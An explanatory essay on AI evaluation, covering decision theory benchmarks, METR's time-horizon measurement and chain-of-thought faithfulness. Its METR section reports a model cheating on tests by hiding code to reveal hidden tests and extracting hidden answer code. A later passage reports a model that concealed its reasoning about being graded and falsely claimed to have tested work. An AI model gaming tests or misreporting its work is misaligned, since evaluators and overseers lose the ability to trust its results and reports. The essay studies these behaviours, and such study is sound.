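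| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *causal decision theory*, she should compare what her options would cause. Her choice can't change what is in the boxes, and in each column she gets $1,000 more by taking both. If the million is there with probability q, she can expect $1,000,000q from one box and $1,000,000q + $1,000 from two.

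Under *evidential decision theory*, she treats her choice as evidence about what is in the boxes. If the predictor is right with probability a, she can expect $1,000,000a if she takes one box and $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000 if she takes both. When a is 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box is better whenever a is above 0.5005.

Looking at results doesn't settle this dispute. Suppose a thousand people take one box, a thousand take both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time in each group. The first group leaves with an average of $990,000 and the second with $11,000. The evidential theorist says that her advice made people rich. The causal theorist answers that every one-boxer would have left with another $1,000 by taking both, and that the predictor had given them better boxes. Both are right about the record, but they disagree about whether to compare people who chose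 differently or to compare each person's two options.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that many theorists have called one theory best for this problem without specifying an objective measure of performance. Its own measure is the expected utility of deciding by each theory within an explicit causal model. This makes the comparison precise, but a causal theorist can object that the measure credits a theory with money that the predictor gives people who hold it.

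Evidential theory seems to do worse in another standard case, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses this as an example of causal theory doing better. A person who enjoys smoking should smoke according to causal theory but abstain according to evidential theory, even though abstaining won't remove the lesion. Many evidential theorists deny that their theory has this implication. They argue that if she can already feel the urge to smoke, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

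### Which theory a model's answers fit

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of questions, now called DTBench, to test language models on problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, the current version has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, which have none. Someone who would take both boxes can still know that evidential decision theory recommends taking only one, so people who disagree about what to choose can agree on how to score questions about what each theory recommends. Random guessing would score 40% on the 407 questions, and Cooper and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Fable 5 gets 98% of them right.

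More capable models also tend to favour evidential theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld's group with establishing this trend and notes that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. The trend would support evidential theory only with a further premise, such as that models that reason better are more likely to endorse the right theory. Skill alone doesn't settle the question among people, since many philosophers who understand both theories thoroughly would take both boxes.

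Training may also explain a model's attitude. Newer models may have learned from more text by people who favour taking one box. Training could also push models towards causal theory. Suppose developers have copies of a model play each other in a game where a selfish move earns more against any given opponent, and reinforce the moves that score above the group's average. The copies will learn the selfish move, which causal theory recommends, even if they would all do better by cooperating. In neither case would the model's attitude depend on which theory is right.

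The game in this example is the prisoner's dilemma. Say each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so causal theory recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy who will make the same choice, evidential theory recommends cooperating, because each player then gets 3 points instead of 1.

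Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, six of the models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

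It is tempting to call the six evidential theorists and GPT 5.4 mini a causal theorist. But the score doesn't say what the other player does when it makes a different choice. Let s be the probability that it makes the same one. Most often, the models assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs above, cooperating then earns 3s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above one third. A few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of whatever they did. Cooperating still earns 3s, but defecting now earns

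s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s,

so cooperating is better only if s is above five sevenths, or about 71%. A model that defects at 50% might therefore be following causal theory, or evidential theory with the second assumption.

Some of the choices fit neither theory well. Three models sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores based on random noise. Perhaps the word "similarity" affected them more than any calculation did.

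### Three time horizons from one set of runs

People can agree on what a task requires and still disagree about how to count attempts that break its rules. In June, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), it does not measure how long the model can keep running.

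METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depends on how it treats these runs.

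| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 8 hours. It solves six honestly, cheats on two and fails two. In ten attempts at 32-hour tasks, it solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. We can find the horizon by fitting the kind of curve METR uses, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles.

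| Treatment of cheating | 8-hour tasks | 32-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12.5 hours |
| Left out | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 72 hours |
| Counted as success | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | None |

In the last row the success rate doesn't fall, so the curve never reaches 50%. Cheating makes such a large difference because it happens mostly in the long tasks, which determine how far the curve extends.

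METR normally counts cheating as failure, which measures how often a model completes tasks within the rules. This underestimates what the model could do honestly if it sometimes cheats on tasks it could have solved. Leaving out runs with cheating assumes that those tasks were no harder for the model than the others, which is doubtful, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. That might interest someone worried about what the model will do to reach a goal, but it is a poor guide to how well the model writes software.

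METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. The comparison suggests a faulty instrument, and METR's tasks are unreliable at such lengths. But better tasks would not make the three figures equal as long as the model kept cheating, because the figures would still measure different things.

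METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, much as experimenters judged Wedgwood's clay by other thermometers. However, the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions.

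### Right answers from wrong steps

A model can also get the right answer by a bad method without breaking any rules. If a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s, she gets 1/4, which is correct. If she crosses out both 2s in 12/24, she gets 1/4 again, but the correct answer is 1/2. She gets one mark out of two if a tester grades only her answers, and none if the tester grades her steps. The marks for her steps are the better guide to how she will do on other fractions.

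Grading steps is especially useful when people don't agree on the answer. LMCA, another test by Cooper and colleagues, contains 560 texts that each defend a position on a subject such as philosophy or decision theory, and 1,461 arguments against them. Researchers rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings correlate with theirs. Epoch AI notes that people can still judge an individual argument in fields where the final answer is contested. For example, people who disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem can agree that an argument misstates the payoffs.

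The norm in this test is the judgement of a few experts, and one researcher rated all but 16 of the arguments. Four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours in total. The raters agreed with each other much more than the models agreed with them, but they still disagreed enough that Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85 out of 100. But experts with similar training can share an error, as clocks of the same design can, and a model that avoided the error would lose marks.

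Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what engineers call a *chain of thought*, but the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. Kundu and colleagues used these texts to explain why models cooperated. At high similarity, up to 96% of the texts contained the argument that similar players will choose alike. This supports their explanation only if the argument influenced the choice.

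Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives some reason for caution. It reports that the model often reasoned about being graded and did not always say so, and it describes a case in which the model claimed to have tested some work from end to end when it had not. Training can make this worse, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. METR therefore credited OpenAI for avoiding training against the chain of thought.

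A mathematician can check a written proof line by line without knowing what produced it, but an engineer who wants to predict a model's next answer needs to know what produced the current one. She can investigate by changing a step. If the model has written 7 × 8 = 56 in the middle of a long calculation, she can replace 56 with 54 and let the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, the model may not have used that line, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.
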